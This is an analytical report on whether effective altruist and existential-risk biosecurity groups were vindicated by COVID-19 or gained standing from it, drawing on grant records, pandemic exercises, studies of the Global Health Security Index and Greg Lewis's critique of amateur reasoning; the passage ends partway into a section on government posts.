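# Did effective altruist and existential-risk biosecurity groups gain standing from COVID-19?

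## Who warned of pandemics before 2020, and who funded them?

In the years before COVID-19, a small network of donors, policy institutes and academic researchers warned that the world was not ready for a severe pandemic. Some belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Some studied existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Others were specialists in public health and national security who had worked on epidemics and biological weapons for decades, and who took EA money when it was offered. COVID-19 raised the question of whether those who had given warnings would now have more say.

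Vindication, which means being shown by events to have been right, is different from standing, which is the ability to get a hearing and affect decisions. Standing shows up in government posts, money, access to decision-makers, and policies that governments adopt. A forecaster can be vindicated and still not be consulted, and many people have influence without having forecast anything. A group can also gain on one measure of standing but not on another. For example, a senator who spends a day in a simulated pandemic has granted access, which takes little effort, but the law may not change. Judging whether a group gained standing from COVID-19 also requires knowing how much it had in 2019, when some of these groups already had a good deal.

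### Four groups under one label

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the main EA-aligned grantmaker and made biosecurity and pandemic preparedness one of its focus areas. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its funds.

Much of its biosecurity money went to health-security institutes, policy centres with credentialed staff and long-standing government contacts. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security dates from 1998. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction, runs a biosecurity programme. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, formerly the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, presses for changes in US policy, and its members were political insiders. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense Receives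 $1.3 Million Grant* lists former senator Joe Lieberman and former governor Tom Ridge as co-chairs, and former health secretary Donna Shalala and former Senate majority leader Tom Daschle among the other members. The panel published its main report, on gaps in American biodefence, in October 2015.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk started by asking which events could end humanity, and counted engineered pathogens among them. In December 2017 the Oxford institute took this concern to Geneva, where states were meeting about the treaty that bans biological weapons. The programme of its two-hour side event, *Global Catastrophic Biological Risk* (2017), included a talk on existential risk and another on how to predict the most dangerous actors. Researchers at the Cambridge centre helped to draw up a research agenda for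 Britain, *80 questions for UK biological security* (Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues, 2021), but it was published in January 2021, too late to count as a warning.

The last group backed the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a fund launched in 2017 for vaccines against epidemic diseases. Its members were mostly governments and large health foundations, and most had no connection with effective altruism.

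People understandably treat these groups as one, because staff moved between them. Andrew Snyder-Beattie was director of research at the Oxford institute and later handled biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy. Jaime Yassif also handled biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy, then joined the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) to do work funded by a new Open Philanthropy grant, according to NTI's *NTI Receives Grant*. Crystal Watson of the Johns Hopkins centre spoke at an effective altruist conference in San Francisco, and her talk, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2018), covered how effective altruists might get involved.

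However, groups that shared staff and money did not necessarily share priorities. In its grant write-up, *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), Open Philanthropy said the centre was interested in global catastrophes but did not seem to rank them as highly as Open Philanthropy did.

### What counts as a global catastrophic biological risk

The term "global catastrophic biological risk" (GCBR) did the most to connect the institutes with the existential-risk researchers. The Johns Hopkins centre proposed a definition in July 2017, in work that Open Philanthropy supported. *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition of Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2017) defines GCBRs as events in which a biological agent could cause a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments, international bodies and private companies could not contain even by acting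 together. The agent may emerge naturally, be released deliberately, or escape from a laboratory that engineered it. Left unchecked, such an event would cause great suffering, loss of life, and sustained damage to governments, international relationships, economies, societal stability or global security.

This definition requires a loss of control rather than a minimum death toll, so whether an event qualifies depends on the response as well as the germ. Megan Palmer and colleagues at Stanford argued in one of ten commentaries published alongside the definition that fragile public health systems could turn an otherwise manageable risk into a GCBR. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, added that if a single biological event were to kill 100 million people, there was a good chance that nobody would recognise its scale at the start.

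The commentators had different disasters in mind. Yassif, then at Open Philanthropy, was most worried about novel pathogens that people might engineer in the coming decades. Elizabeth Cameron of NTI wrote that the world was unprepared, particularly for an airborne pandemic that spread fast and killed many people. In *Human Agency and Global Catastrophic Biorisks*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) considered the extreme case, in which extinction or permanent collapse would prevent many thousands of future generations from existing.

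Later definitions moved towards that extreme. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) defines GCBRs by severe damage to human civilisation, potentially jeopardising its long-term survival. The wording matters for any claim of vindication, since a real pandemic can more easily meet a looser definition. Few people used the term before 2020. *Risk communication strategies for the very worst of cases*, from the Johns Hopkins centre, described GCBRs as an emerging concern among "a discrete set of scientists and organizations" located mainly in Europe and the United States.

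### The case in numbers

Why spend scarce money on a catastrophe that will probably never happen? Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, answered with a cost-effectiveness estimate. Their formula is short:

cost per life-year saved = C ÷ (N × L × R)

C is the cost of a protective measure, N is the number of events expected per century, L is the number of life-years lost in each event, and R is the share of the risk that the measure removes.

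For C, they used the World Bank's estimate that it would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year, over five years, to bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards. They put the cost over a century at about $250 billion, allowing for cheaper maintenance and occasional upgrades. They set R at 20% for ordinary biological attacks because the World Bank thought such systems would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. They cut it to 1% for extinction because anyone designing a pathogen to kill everybody would presumably design it to beat medical countermeasures.

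L is the number of life-years lost, including those of future people. An ordinary death counts as 50. Extinction also prevents the lives of everyone who would have come afterwards. If Earth would otherwise have had a constant population of ten billion for another 1.6 million years, the loss is 1.6 × 10¹⁶ life-years, rounded to 10¹⁶ in the calculation.

N is the hard part, since there is no record of extinctions to count. The authors made three rough estimates.

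- The first comes from an informal survey at an Oxford conference in 2008. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and 0.05% for a natural one.
- The second starts from a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance of a global pandemic from an accident in US research on potentially pandemic pathogens at 0.002% to 0.1%. The authors doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four, on the assumption that the United States does a quarter of such research. They then supposed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in existential catastrophe, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary.
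- The third extrapolates from past violence. Attacks with biological or chemical weapons become about three times rarer each time the death toll rises tenfold. Extending that line to five billion deaths, and assuming one attack a year and a one-in-ten chance that so vast a toll leads on to extinction, gives a yearly risk of 1.4 in a million. A similar sum for wars gives 5 in ten million.

| Type of event | Expected number per century (N) | Loss per event (L) | Risk removed (R) | Cost per life-year |
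|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 100 | 1–10 deaths | 20% | $25m–$250m |
| Event | 10 | 100–1,000 deaths | 20% | $2.5m–$25m |
| Disaster | 1 | 10,000–100,000 deaths | 20% | $250,000–$2.5m |
| Extinction (survey) | 0.0005–0.02 | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $0.125–$5 |
| Extinction (laboratory research) | 0.0000016–0.00008 | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $31–$1,600 |
| Extinction (past violence) | 0.00005–0.00014 | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $18–$50 |

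The least favourable extinction figure, 0.0000016, multiplied by 10¹⁶ life-years and by 1%, gives 160 million life-years. At a total cost of $250 billion, that is about $1,600 per life-year. The lowest figure for an ordinary disaster is $250,000 per life-year, more than 150 times as much.

Nearly all of this gap comes from L. The worst disaster in the table destroys five million life-years and extinction destroys two billion times as many, so the conclusion holds even if the probability of extinction is tiny. The argument is hard to resist for anyone who accepts the welfare of people a million years from now as a reason to spend money today, but people who doubt that, or who think the extra million years unlikely, have little reason to accept the headline numbers. David Thorstad discussed the paper in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of blog posts on how such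 estimates become inflated.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie anticipated part of this and reran the figures with future benefits discounted at 5% a year. Using the survey's probabilities, a life-year then costs $1,300 to $52,000, which is within the roughly $100,000 that rich countries accept for health care. Using the other two estimates, it costs $190,000 to $16 million, and they concede that ordinary health spending would be the better buy. They maintain that preventing extinction is still better value than preventing small attacks, but this claim is less secure than they suggest, because $16 million is well above the table's undiscounted cost for preventing a disaster. They also advised funding more research before anyone committed large sums on such unreliable evidence.

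The table jumps from 100,000 deaths to human extinction, and that gap matters at least as much to the question of vindication as what the table includes. The paper describes two categories in between, crises and global catastrophic risks, but gives no cost figure for either, and a pandemic that kills millions belongs there. Apart from the survey's 0.05%, the probabilities concern weapons, war and laboratories. The paper does not forecast anything like COVID-19, but it makes a case for taking the worst pandemics seriously, and some of its advice (broad-spectrum diagnostics, vaccine templates adaptable to new germs) would also help against a natural outbreak.

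### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy's grants began small, with $300,000 recommended for the Blue Ribbon panel in April 2015. It recommended another $1.3 million for the panel in 2016, then a $500,000 top-up, and $2,588,162 in January 2018. NTI received $6 million over three years for its biosecurity programme in October 2017. It also received a grant in July 2018 towards a Global Health Security Index, which measures countries' preparedness, and $1,904,942 in November 2018 for *Projects to Reduce Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*.

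The Johns Hopkins centre received the most. In January 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $16 million over three years, the funder's largest grant in the field at that point. Open Philanthropy expected the centre's annual budget to rise from $5.3 million to about $8 million, of which the grant would cover roughly two-thirds. Part of the money was meant to free staff time from government contracts, which Open Philanthropy thought had limited the centre's independence. The centre planned to spend about a third of its funds and staff time on global catastrophic risks and the rest on general health security.

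Three years before the pandemic, Open Philanthropy also assessed what the centre had achieved. Its assessment is a useful baseline because it came from a sympathetic funder with money at stake. It thought the centre had strongly influenced policy in the late 1990s and early 2000s, helped by alarm in Washington after the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters of 2001. It saw "less clear evidence of policy impact in recent years", and blamed tight funding, dependence on government grants and a loss of official interest. However, former staff had gone on to serve in the US government, and officials there and abroad still came to the centre for advice.

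The centre's next large grant from Open Philanthropy was $20,192,755, again over three years. The donor updated that figure in July 2022. Excluding that grant, the grants listed here with known amounts total about $28.6 million for the three institutes between 2015 and 2018.

### Clade X and Event 201

Some of the centre's best-known projects were tabletop exercises, in which prominent people play leaders in an invented crisis. The centre staged Dark Winter and Atlantic Storm before Open Philanthropy became involved, and Open Philanthropy paid for the next two exercises.

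The Clade X pandemic exercise took place in Washington on 15 May 2018, before an invited audience of nearly 150. According to the centre's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018), ten players acted as a president's advisers while a new respiratory virus spread from Germany and Venezuela. In the scenario, it turned out to be a parainfluenza virus with genetic elements of Nipah virus, which a fringe group had engineered and released to shrink the human population. There was no vaccine, and within a year the virus had killed 150 million people, including 15 million Americans.

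The centre then set out six goals for the United States. The country should be able to produce vaccines and drugs for new pathogens within months, help build a lasting global health security system, and strengthen public health at home. It should also have a plan for using all its health-care assets in a catastrophe, an international strategy for research that increases pandemic risks, and a national security community that is ready for epidemics. A background paper, *Implications of Clade X for National Policy*, defined the first goal as having enough safe and effective countermeasures for the whole population within a few months of recognising the event.

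The cast list is evidence of the centre's standing. The centre's *Clade X* page lists a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a former deputy attorney general and Tom Daschle, who also sat on the Blue Ribbon panel. Nearly all the players were former officials, though Susan Brooks was a serving member of Congress. A later session, described in CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise*, had more people in power among its players, including three members of Congress and two senior administration officials.

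Event 201 followed in New York on 18 October 2019, co-hosted by the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Its fictional pathogen was a coronavirus called CAPS, according to Diplomatic Courier's *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts*, and the coincidence with COVID-19 later attracted much attention. The centre's *Event 201* page describes a three-and-a-half-hour discussion among 15 leaders from business, government and public health. They included George Gao, head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention; Avril Haines, a former US deputy national security adviser; and Jane Halton, chair of CEPI. Representatives of Marriott, Lufthansa and UPS also took part.

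The guest list helps to explain the recommendations, which lean heavily on companies. The three hosts, in a joint call to action (2020), asked governments, international organisations and businesses to:

- plan how to use essential corporate capabilities in a large pandemic;
- enlarge international stockpiles of medical countermeasures;
- keep travel and trade going during severe pandemics;
- put more money into developing vaccines, treatments and tests and into making them at speed;
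- recognise the economic burden of pandemics and push for better preparedness;
- make it a priority to reduce the economic damage from epidemics;
- work on ways to counter misinformation before the next pandemic.

Both lists include faster vaccine production, but only the Clade X goals cover dangerous research. The hosts published the later list on 17 January 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading and the centre had a statement about it posted beside the recommendations. The written advice, unlike the exercise itself, therefore barely counts as an advance warning.

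### The rest of effective altruism gave little

Pandemics were an established topic in the movement's discussions and career advice. In April 2018, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact, published an interview with Tom Inglesby, the Johns Hopkins centre's director. Its long profile of the problem, *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* by Gregory Lewis of the Oxford institute, came out on 9 March 2020, when the pandemic was well under way.

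The Long-Term Future Fund pools money from EA donors who want to improve humanity's long-run prospects. A December 2020 search of its record found five grants for work on pandemics, totaling $114,000. AI had received about 19 times as much. Open Philanthropy's known grants to the three institutes by the end of 2018 were about 250 times as large as those five grants combined.

Members of Giving What We Can pledge a share of their income to charity, and the organisation lists the donations they report. The Johns Hopkins centre ranked 58th among the top 100 recipients, with $257,000 from 17 donors. The only other dedicated biosecurity recipient in the top 100 was a company, Telis Bioscience, with $250,000 from one donor. Together they received less than 0.5% of the money given to the top 100. These figures include donations made after the pandemic began.

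These are one person's counts from two sets of records, and they may miss gifts made elsewhere. Small donors could also have reasonably decided that a field with a funder as rich as Open Philanthropy did not need another few thousand dollars. But the Long-Term Future Fund put far more into AI risk than into pandemics, even though Open Philanthropy was funding both.

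## Did COVID-19 prove them right?

People who say that effective altruists and biosecurity specialists were right about COVID-19 may mean any of three things. The first is the general warning, made before 2020, that a severe pandemic was likely and the world was unprepared. The second is the alarm that some in these groups raised between January and March 2020, when many in Europe and America still saw the virus as a problem for China. The third is the advice on masks, borders and lockdowns. Someone could be right about one of these and wrong about another, as one Johns Hopkins scholar was in a single lecture.

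### The general warning

The general warning came true. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal times. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, puts the figure at about 18 million.

However, many others had given much the same warning, including in official reports that a minister could have read without ever hearing of effective altruism. In February 2018 the WHO added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown germ that could cause a serious international epidemic, to its list of research priorities. In January 2019 the US intelligence agencies told Congress that the country and the world remained vulnerable to a flu pandemic or another large outbreak, which could cause massive death and disability and damage the world economy. The Global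 Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert panel set up by the WHO and the World Bank, went further in September 2019, a month before Event 201. It warned that a fast-moving respiratory germ could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy.

The warning was also fairly easy to get right because it rarely came with a date. One exception is the 2008 Oxford survey that Millett and Snyder-Beattie drew on. Its median participant also gave a 60% chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people by 2100. Influenza pandemics had each killed roughly that many or more in 1918, 1957 and 1968, so the estimate was, if anything, low.

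The existential-risk researchers did make one unusual claim, that the worst danger came from germs people might engineer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put numbers on it in *The Precipice*, which he wrote before the outbreak and published in March 2020. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and about 1 in 30 from engineered ones. He therefore put the engineered risk at more than 300 times the natural one, although he meant both figures only as rough orders of magnitude.

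COVID-19 is weak evidence about either number. The low figure for natural pandemics rests on the fact that humans have survived natural diseases for some 2,000 centuries, so the risk of extinction in any one century cannot be very high. A pandemic that killed about one person in 500 fits that record. The figure for engineered pandemics depends on several things going wrong in turn:

risk = chance that someone makes and releases such a germ × chance that the response fails to stop it × chance that the damage is permanent

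A natural outbreak doesn't show whether anyone will build a biological weapon, and COVID-19 came nowhere near causing permanent collapse. It did test how well the world responds to a pandemic, with mixed results. Many governments were slow and disorganised, which is a reason to raise the estimated risk, but scientists had working vaccines within a year, which is a reason to lower it, at least for germs not designed to defeat vaccines. If the virus escaped from a laboratory, which remains in dispute, the pandemic would also be evidence about the risk of laboratory accidents.

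Gregory Lewis, then acting head of biosecurity research at the Oxford institute, discussed the pandemic during the first wave in an interview, *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He agreed that COVID-19 was a global catastrophe in the ordinary sense, but did not count it as a global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR), his own subject, because it did not threaten the long-term future of civilisation. He excluded the Black Death and the 1918 flu for the same reason.

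Lewis thought that a disaster on that scale was more likely to come from the misuse of biotechnology than from nature. He admitted that the record offered little support for this, since laboratory accidents and biological attacks have killed far fewer people than ordinary infections. He argued partly by analogy with cars. Most road deaths are accidental, but the car incidents that kill the most people at once tend to be deliberate attacks.

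COVID-19 fits the 2017 Johns Hopkins definition of a global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR), which depends on loss of control, better than it fits Lewis's stricter one. Under Lewis's definition, the event that existential-risk researchers feared most has not happened, so nobody can yet say whether they were right about it.

### The index that ranked the United States first

In October 2019 NTI, the Johns Hopkins centre and the Economist Intelligence Unit also published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. Outsiders could check these scores country by country. Open Philanthropy, the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the Robertson Foundation paid for the index.

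*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) describes how the index worked. A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries drew up 34 indicators and 85 sub-indicators in six categories: prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which covers political and social conditions. Each country received a score from 0 to 100. The average was about 40, and even high-income countries averaged only about 50. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, both well inside the top band of "most prepared" countries.

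The low average fits the general warning, and the Index's makers said at the time that no country was fully prepared. The ranking was harder to defend once the deaths began. Abbey and colleagues ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to 15 May 2020. New Zealand did best, though it had come only 35th in the world on the Index. The United States came 32nd, Britain 35th, and the Netherlands, third on the Index, came last. Countries with better Index ranks tended to do worse (rank correlation −0.41), though Australia was fourth on the Index and second in performance.

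The comparison was crude. Its recovery figures are plainly unreliable, since they put the recovery rate at 124% in New Zealand and 0.35% in the Netherlands. But even without them, adding up the ranks for cases, deaths and tests puts the same five countries at the bottom: Spain, the United States, the Netherlands, Britain and Sweden.

Other researchers got similar results. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* describes two of the early studies. Baum and colleagues found that the Index was a poor predictor across all 195 countries. Haider and colleagues recommended adding more measures to both the Index and the Joint External Evaluation, the WHO's scoring system for preparedness. The two systems give similar scores, so if the institutes made a mistake, the official experts made it too.

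*The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) later gathered 20 studies that compared the Index with what happened during the pandemic. Many looked at several outcomes.

| Outcome | Studies | No clear link | Higher-scoring countries did worse | Higher-scoring countries did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases and testing | 13 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
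| Speed of spread | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Deaths as a share of cases | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Deaths in the population | 12 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Recovery and vaccination | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The row for deaths in the population adds up to 13 because one study found that higher-scoring countries did worse early in the pandemic and better after 2021. Prasiska and colleagues concluded that the Index does not fully capture a country's ability to respond but is still useful for finding gaps. A count like this gives a snapshot from the first few months as much weight as a study of two full years, even though the choice of dates greatly affects the result. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and Britain over time. Early on, higher scores went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July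 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55).

Early figures might mislead because high-scoring countries tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 mostly killed old people. These countries also count their dead more completely, and the virus reached many of them sooner, before doctors knew how to treat it. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* acknowledges that the Index failed most of the published tests, but attributes the odd result largely to these distortions and to oversimplified analysis.

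### What happened after adjusting for age

The most thorough attempt to correct for age and under-reporting came from Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, because a country can fail to diagnose COVID-19 and still notice that more people are dying. They then calculated a ratio for each of 183 countries:

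mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over all ages of (US COVID-19 death rate at that age × number of people of that age)

The bottom half of the formula is the number of deaths a country would have had if its people had died at the same rate as Americans of the same age. If that number is 10,000 and the country had 18,000 excess deaths, its ratio is 1.8, close to the world average of 1.79.

Before the adjustment for age, higher scores were very weakly correlated with more excess deaths (0.11). After it, they were correlated with fewer (−0.39). The relationship also held after an adjustment for national income, with each extra five points on the Index associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. These figures use the 2021 edition of the Index, but Ledesma and colleagues got nearly identical results from the edition published before the pandemic.

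This support for the Index depends on which death estimates one uses. Ledesma and colleagues used IHME's, and the relationship disappeared when they repeated the analysis with estimates from the WHO and from *The Economist*. In countries that scored below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's, a large enough difference to change the result.

Ledesma and colleagues favour IHME's estimates because the other two seem to rely more on the deaths that governments reported, and poor countries missed many. They cite post-mortem research in Zambia that found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. But few countries in sub-Saharan Africa or Asia had good death records, so IHME's numbers there come largely from a statistical model. If the model uses measures of development that also raise a country's Index score, part of the relationship may come from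 the model.

Five of the eight authors worked for NTI, which helped build the Index, or for the Gates Foundation, which helped fund it. That does not make the work wrong, and they reported the unwelcome results openly. But they also wrote that their analysis confirms that preparing for pandemics reduces deaths. It cannot confirm this, because it relies on a correlation across countries that disappears with a different data source.

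One category, the risk environment, did hold up with all three sets of estimates. Countries with effective governments, sound infrastructure and less social exclusion lost fewer people. Biosecurity institutes can't change most of these conditions. Countries that had rehearsed their response plans did not do clearly better than those that had not, which is an awkward finding for institutes that had put much work into exercises.

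The United States remains the hardest case for the Index's defenders. It ranked 41st of 57 high-income countries even after the adjustment for age and with the more favourable death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues point to conflicting state policies, early rules that held up testing, and mixed messages to the public. They also say the Index was meant as an inventory of each country's resources and plans, not a forecast of how it would behave in a crisis. That defence is reasonable, but it is also a large concession. Britain, for example, could earn points for having a pandemic plan even though the plan was for influenza, and for holding exercises even though officials did not always act on the lessons.

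Islands are another exception. A briefing from PHCC, a public-health communication centre in New Zealand, reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality in non-island countries, but did not meaningfully predict it in island countries. Several islands kept the virus out by closing their borders, and countries earned credit on the Index for avoiding travel restrictions.

### Who raised the alarm early

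Some people in and around effective altruism took the new virus seriously early. Howie Lempel of 80,000 Hours tried and failed to buy a mask in January 2020. A former Open Philanthropy staff member later recalled that Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins centre was calling that month for an all-out effort to make protective equipment. In February 80,000 Hours broadcast an interview with Cassidy Nelson of the Oxford institute about how to stop pandemics, including this one, and the need for social distancing. Late that month Jacob Falkovich, a blogger in the rationalist community (an online movement devoted to clear reasoning that overlaps with effective altruism), published *Seeing the Smoke*. He urged readers to prepare even if everybody around them seemed calm.

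Lewis told Lempel that many effective altruists he knew had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" in seeing the threat, compared with most people and especially most non-experts. He thought most of them had then behaved well, by keeping their distance from people or trying to warn others. A few worked directly on the response, including Jan Kulveit, who set up a project to forecast the epidemic.

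It matters that the comparison is with non-experts, because many experts were early too. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and CEPI was already funding vaccine work. Anyone who believed the WHO that week did not need a blogger's warning in late February. The bloggers were better than most newspaper readers at acting on public information.

Selection is also a problem, because people remember the friend who stocked up in February and forget the ones who said nothing or who had been just as worried about an earlier outbreak that fizzled out. A fair test would compare the full range of opinion among effective altruists with that among public-health experts, and count false alarms as well as correct warnings. The surviving evidence is mostly anecdotes, which support the claim that the community was quicker than the general public but are too weak to show that it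 was quicker than the specialists.

### Masks, borders and lockdowns

Amesh Adalja, a scholar at the Johns Hopkins centre, gave a lecture on the virus on 28 February 2020. He said that no country could contain it, even if some appeared to be doing so, and that governments should not quarantine people to try. Asked whether people should buy masks, he said that would be going overboard. He had travelled abroad the day before without one. He added that N95 respirators were too uncomfortable to wear for long, and that he would at most suggest a surgical mask for people who were ill.

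Adalja's forecast of the spread was better than his advice. The virus eventually reached almost everywhere, so he was right that countries could not keep it out in the long run. But New Zealand, Australia and Vietnam held it back for many months, until vaccines were available or close, and this saved many lives. Others at the centre also played down precautions. In early March its experts recommended against homemade masks, but they reversed this by the end of the month. As late as 6 March they were not discouraging people from travelling as planned.

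The centre at first repeated the official advice on masks. In fairness, few people in Washington or London had the virus in February, and the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were giving similar advice. But the centre was unusually well placed to challenge that advice, because Open Philanthropy's funding had made it independent of government and journalists quoted its staff constantly that spring.

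Amateurs did better on this question, although the evidence was less clear than many of them believed. In April, Lewis only narrowly favoured medical masks for the general public, and he could not tell whether cloth masks would do more good than harm. He worried that people would not wash them and would keep pressing damp, contaminated cloth to their faces. He also cited a randomised trial in which health-care workers who wore cloth masks did worse than the control group. But many of the control group wore medical masks, so the trial could not show whether cloth masks were harmful or medical masks were helpful.

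Lewis's caution rested partly on his mistaken claim that the virus spread mostly through contact. Researchers later established that it spreads mainly through the air, which makes masks much more useful and hand-washing less so. The CDC had begun recommending cloth face coverings two weeks before his interview came out.

Effective altruists mostly agreed with public health experts about borders. The usual view before 2020 was that travel bans delay an epidemic without stopping it. Bans also punish countries for reporting outbreaks honestly, which encourages them to hide the next one. Nelson and her hosts opposed most travel bans in their February interview. Vietnam and New Zealand then showed that early border controls, together with strict measures at home, could keep outbreaks small enough to manage.

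This does not prove that every country should have done the same. The successes were mostly islands or places with tightly controlled borders, and many countries that closed their borders and locked down for months still had terrible outcomes. The mistake was to undervalue delay, which turned out to matter a great deal because vaccines came sooner than most people expected. In April 2020 Lewis called 12 to 18 months almost unprecedentedly fast for a vaccine, and regulators approved the first ones that December.

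The same uncertainty was central to the argument over lockdowns in Britain. The government at first leaned towards mitigation, which means slowing the spread so that hospitals can cope while many people still catch the disease. Many effective altruists demanded suppression, which means cutting infections as far as possible until a vaccine or something similar arrives. Modelling by Imperial College London supported them on one point, suggesting that even well-run mitigation would leave far more seriously ill people than hospitals could treat. Lewis accepted this but was still unsure which policy was better. Suppression might have to go on for months, doing huge harm through lost jobs, loneliness and domestic violence, and the epidemic could return as soon as the policy ended.

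### Right for the wrong reasons

Lewis was annoyed by how effective altruists had reached their opinions. He thought the community's actions were, on balance, to its credit, but said that a "miasma of obnoxious stupidity" had surrounded much of its discussion and that he had considered distancing himself from it. He knew other people with relevant training, more patient than he was, who felt the same. He argued that a movement has reason to worry if approval of it falls as people learn more about the subject.

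Some of Lewis's complaints were about wasted effort. Several effective altruists had worked out for themselves two textbook reasons why early estimates of a disease's death rate go wrong. Some patients who will die have not died yet, which makes the disease look milder than it is, and many mild cases are never counted, which makes it look deadlier. Lempel asked what harm this did if people reached the right answer. Lewis replied that textbooks are quicker, and that much of epidemiology is background knowledge that people cannot pick up one fact at a time.

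Lewis was more troubled by overconfidence. People judged difficult questions after half an hour's thought, ignored published research when he pointed it out, and assumed that Britain's Chief Medical Officer, a former professor of public health, did not understand how cases go uncounted. When the government's scientific advisers released their papers, Lewis concluded that the advisers had been weeks ahead of the effective altruist discussion. He also objected to people at low risk buying up scarce protective equipment. Lempel partly agreed, and said he had felt bad about trying to buy a mask.

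Lewis's most important point for any claim of vindication was that people can be right by luck. Someone who knows nothing will answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time. President Trump was then suggesting that the cure might be worse than the disease. If he turned out two years later to have been correct, few of his critics would praise his judgement, because they would say he had reached his view for bad reasons. Lewis thought the same standard should apply to effective altruists who attacked British policy without considering the hard parts of the problem.

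This standard is fair, but it can make success impossible to demonstrate. Those who called for masks and suppression in March had at least one sound reason, since waiting for better evidence allows many more infections when cases double every few days. Someone can reason well about a decision without mastering the field, and the experts were often slow to change their advice.

Lewis wanted 80,000 Hours to hear more from specialists such as the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Adam Kucharski, and to publish fewer opinions of its own. Lempel worried about taking up the specialists' time during an emergency. Two episodes later, in *Tara Kirk Sell on COVID-19 misinformation, who’s done well and badly*, the 80,000 Hours podcast interviewed a Johns Hopkins researcher on topics including when people are right to mistrust the authorities.

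More than five years later, Lewis returned to the question in an online discussion of his interview. His opinion was somewhat milder but had changed little, and he expected the old transcript to remind him of his own errors. He was fairly sure that effective altruists and rationalists had done better than the general public. Whether they had done better than public-health authorities was much harder to settle, because both groups were large and anyone could pick examples to suit either side. Official advice overemphasized hand-washing, but some rationalists disinfected their groceries and effective altruists put copper tape around their buildings. Governments look dreadful if the silliest G7 policies are compared with the sharpest comments on a forecasting website, but the community looks just as bad if its worst ideas are compared with Singapore's response.

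Even with an agreed list of examples, he saw no obvious way to add them up. The copper tape might cancel out the hand-washing, or it might matter less because fewer people used it. Supporters of either side can excuse a failure as a sensible precaution and dismiss a success as luck. People still disagree about which policies were right, including whether the countries that locked down until vaccines arrived judged the odds well or were just lucky.

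Lewis guessed that effective altruists and rationalists, as a group, had corrected their mistakes about transmission sooner than most of public health had. He has long argued that amateurs should usually defer to experts, and he still thinks so, but he conceded that the pandemic seems, on its face, to support the opposite view.

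## Did governments take their advice or give them posts?

Governments mostly turned to specialists they already knew, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States. Its director, Tom Inglesby, testified at a remote hearing of the Senate's homeland security committee in May 2020, as the centre reported in *Center for Health Security director Dr. Tom Inglesby briefs the US Senate* (2020). He also advised the governor of Maryland on the response and served on a national commission on COVID-19 and criminal justice. After the November election, he joined the Biden transition team that reviewed the federal health department. The centre's deputy director, Anita Cicero, said in an announcement that the federal government and many state leaders had sought its guidance since the pandemic began (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2021).

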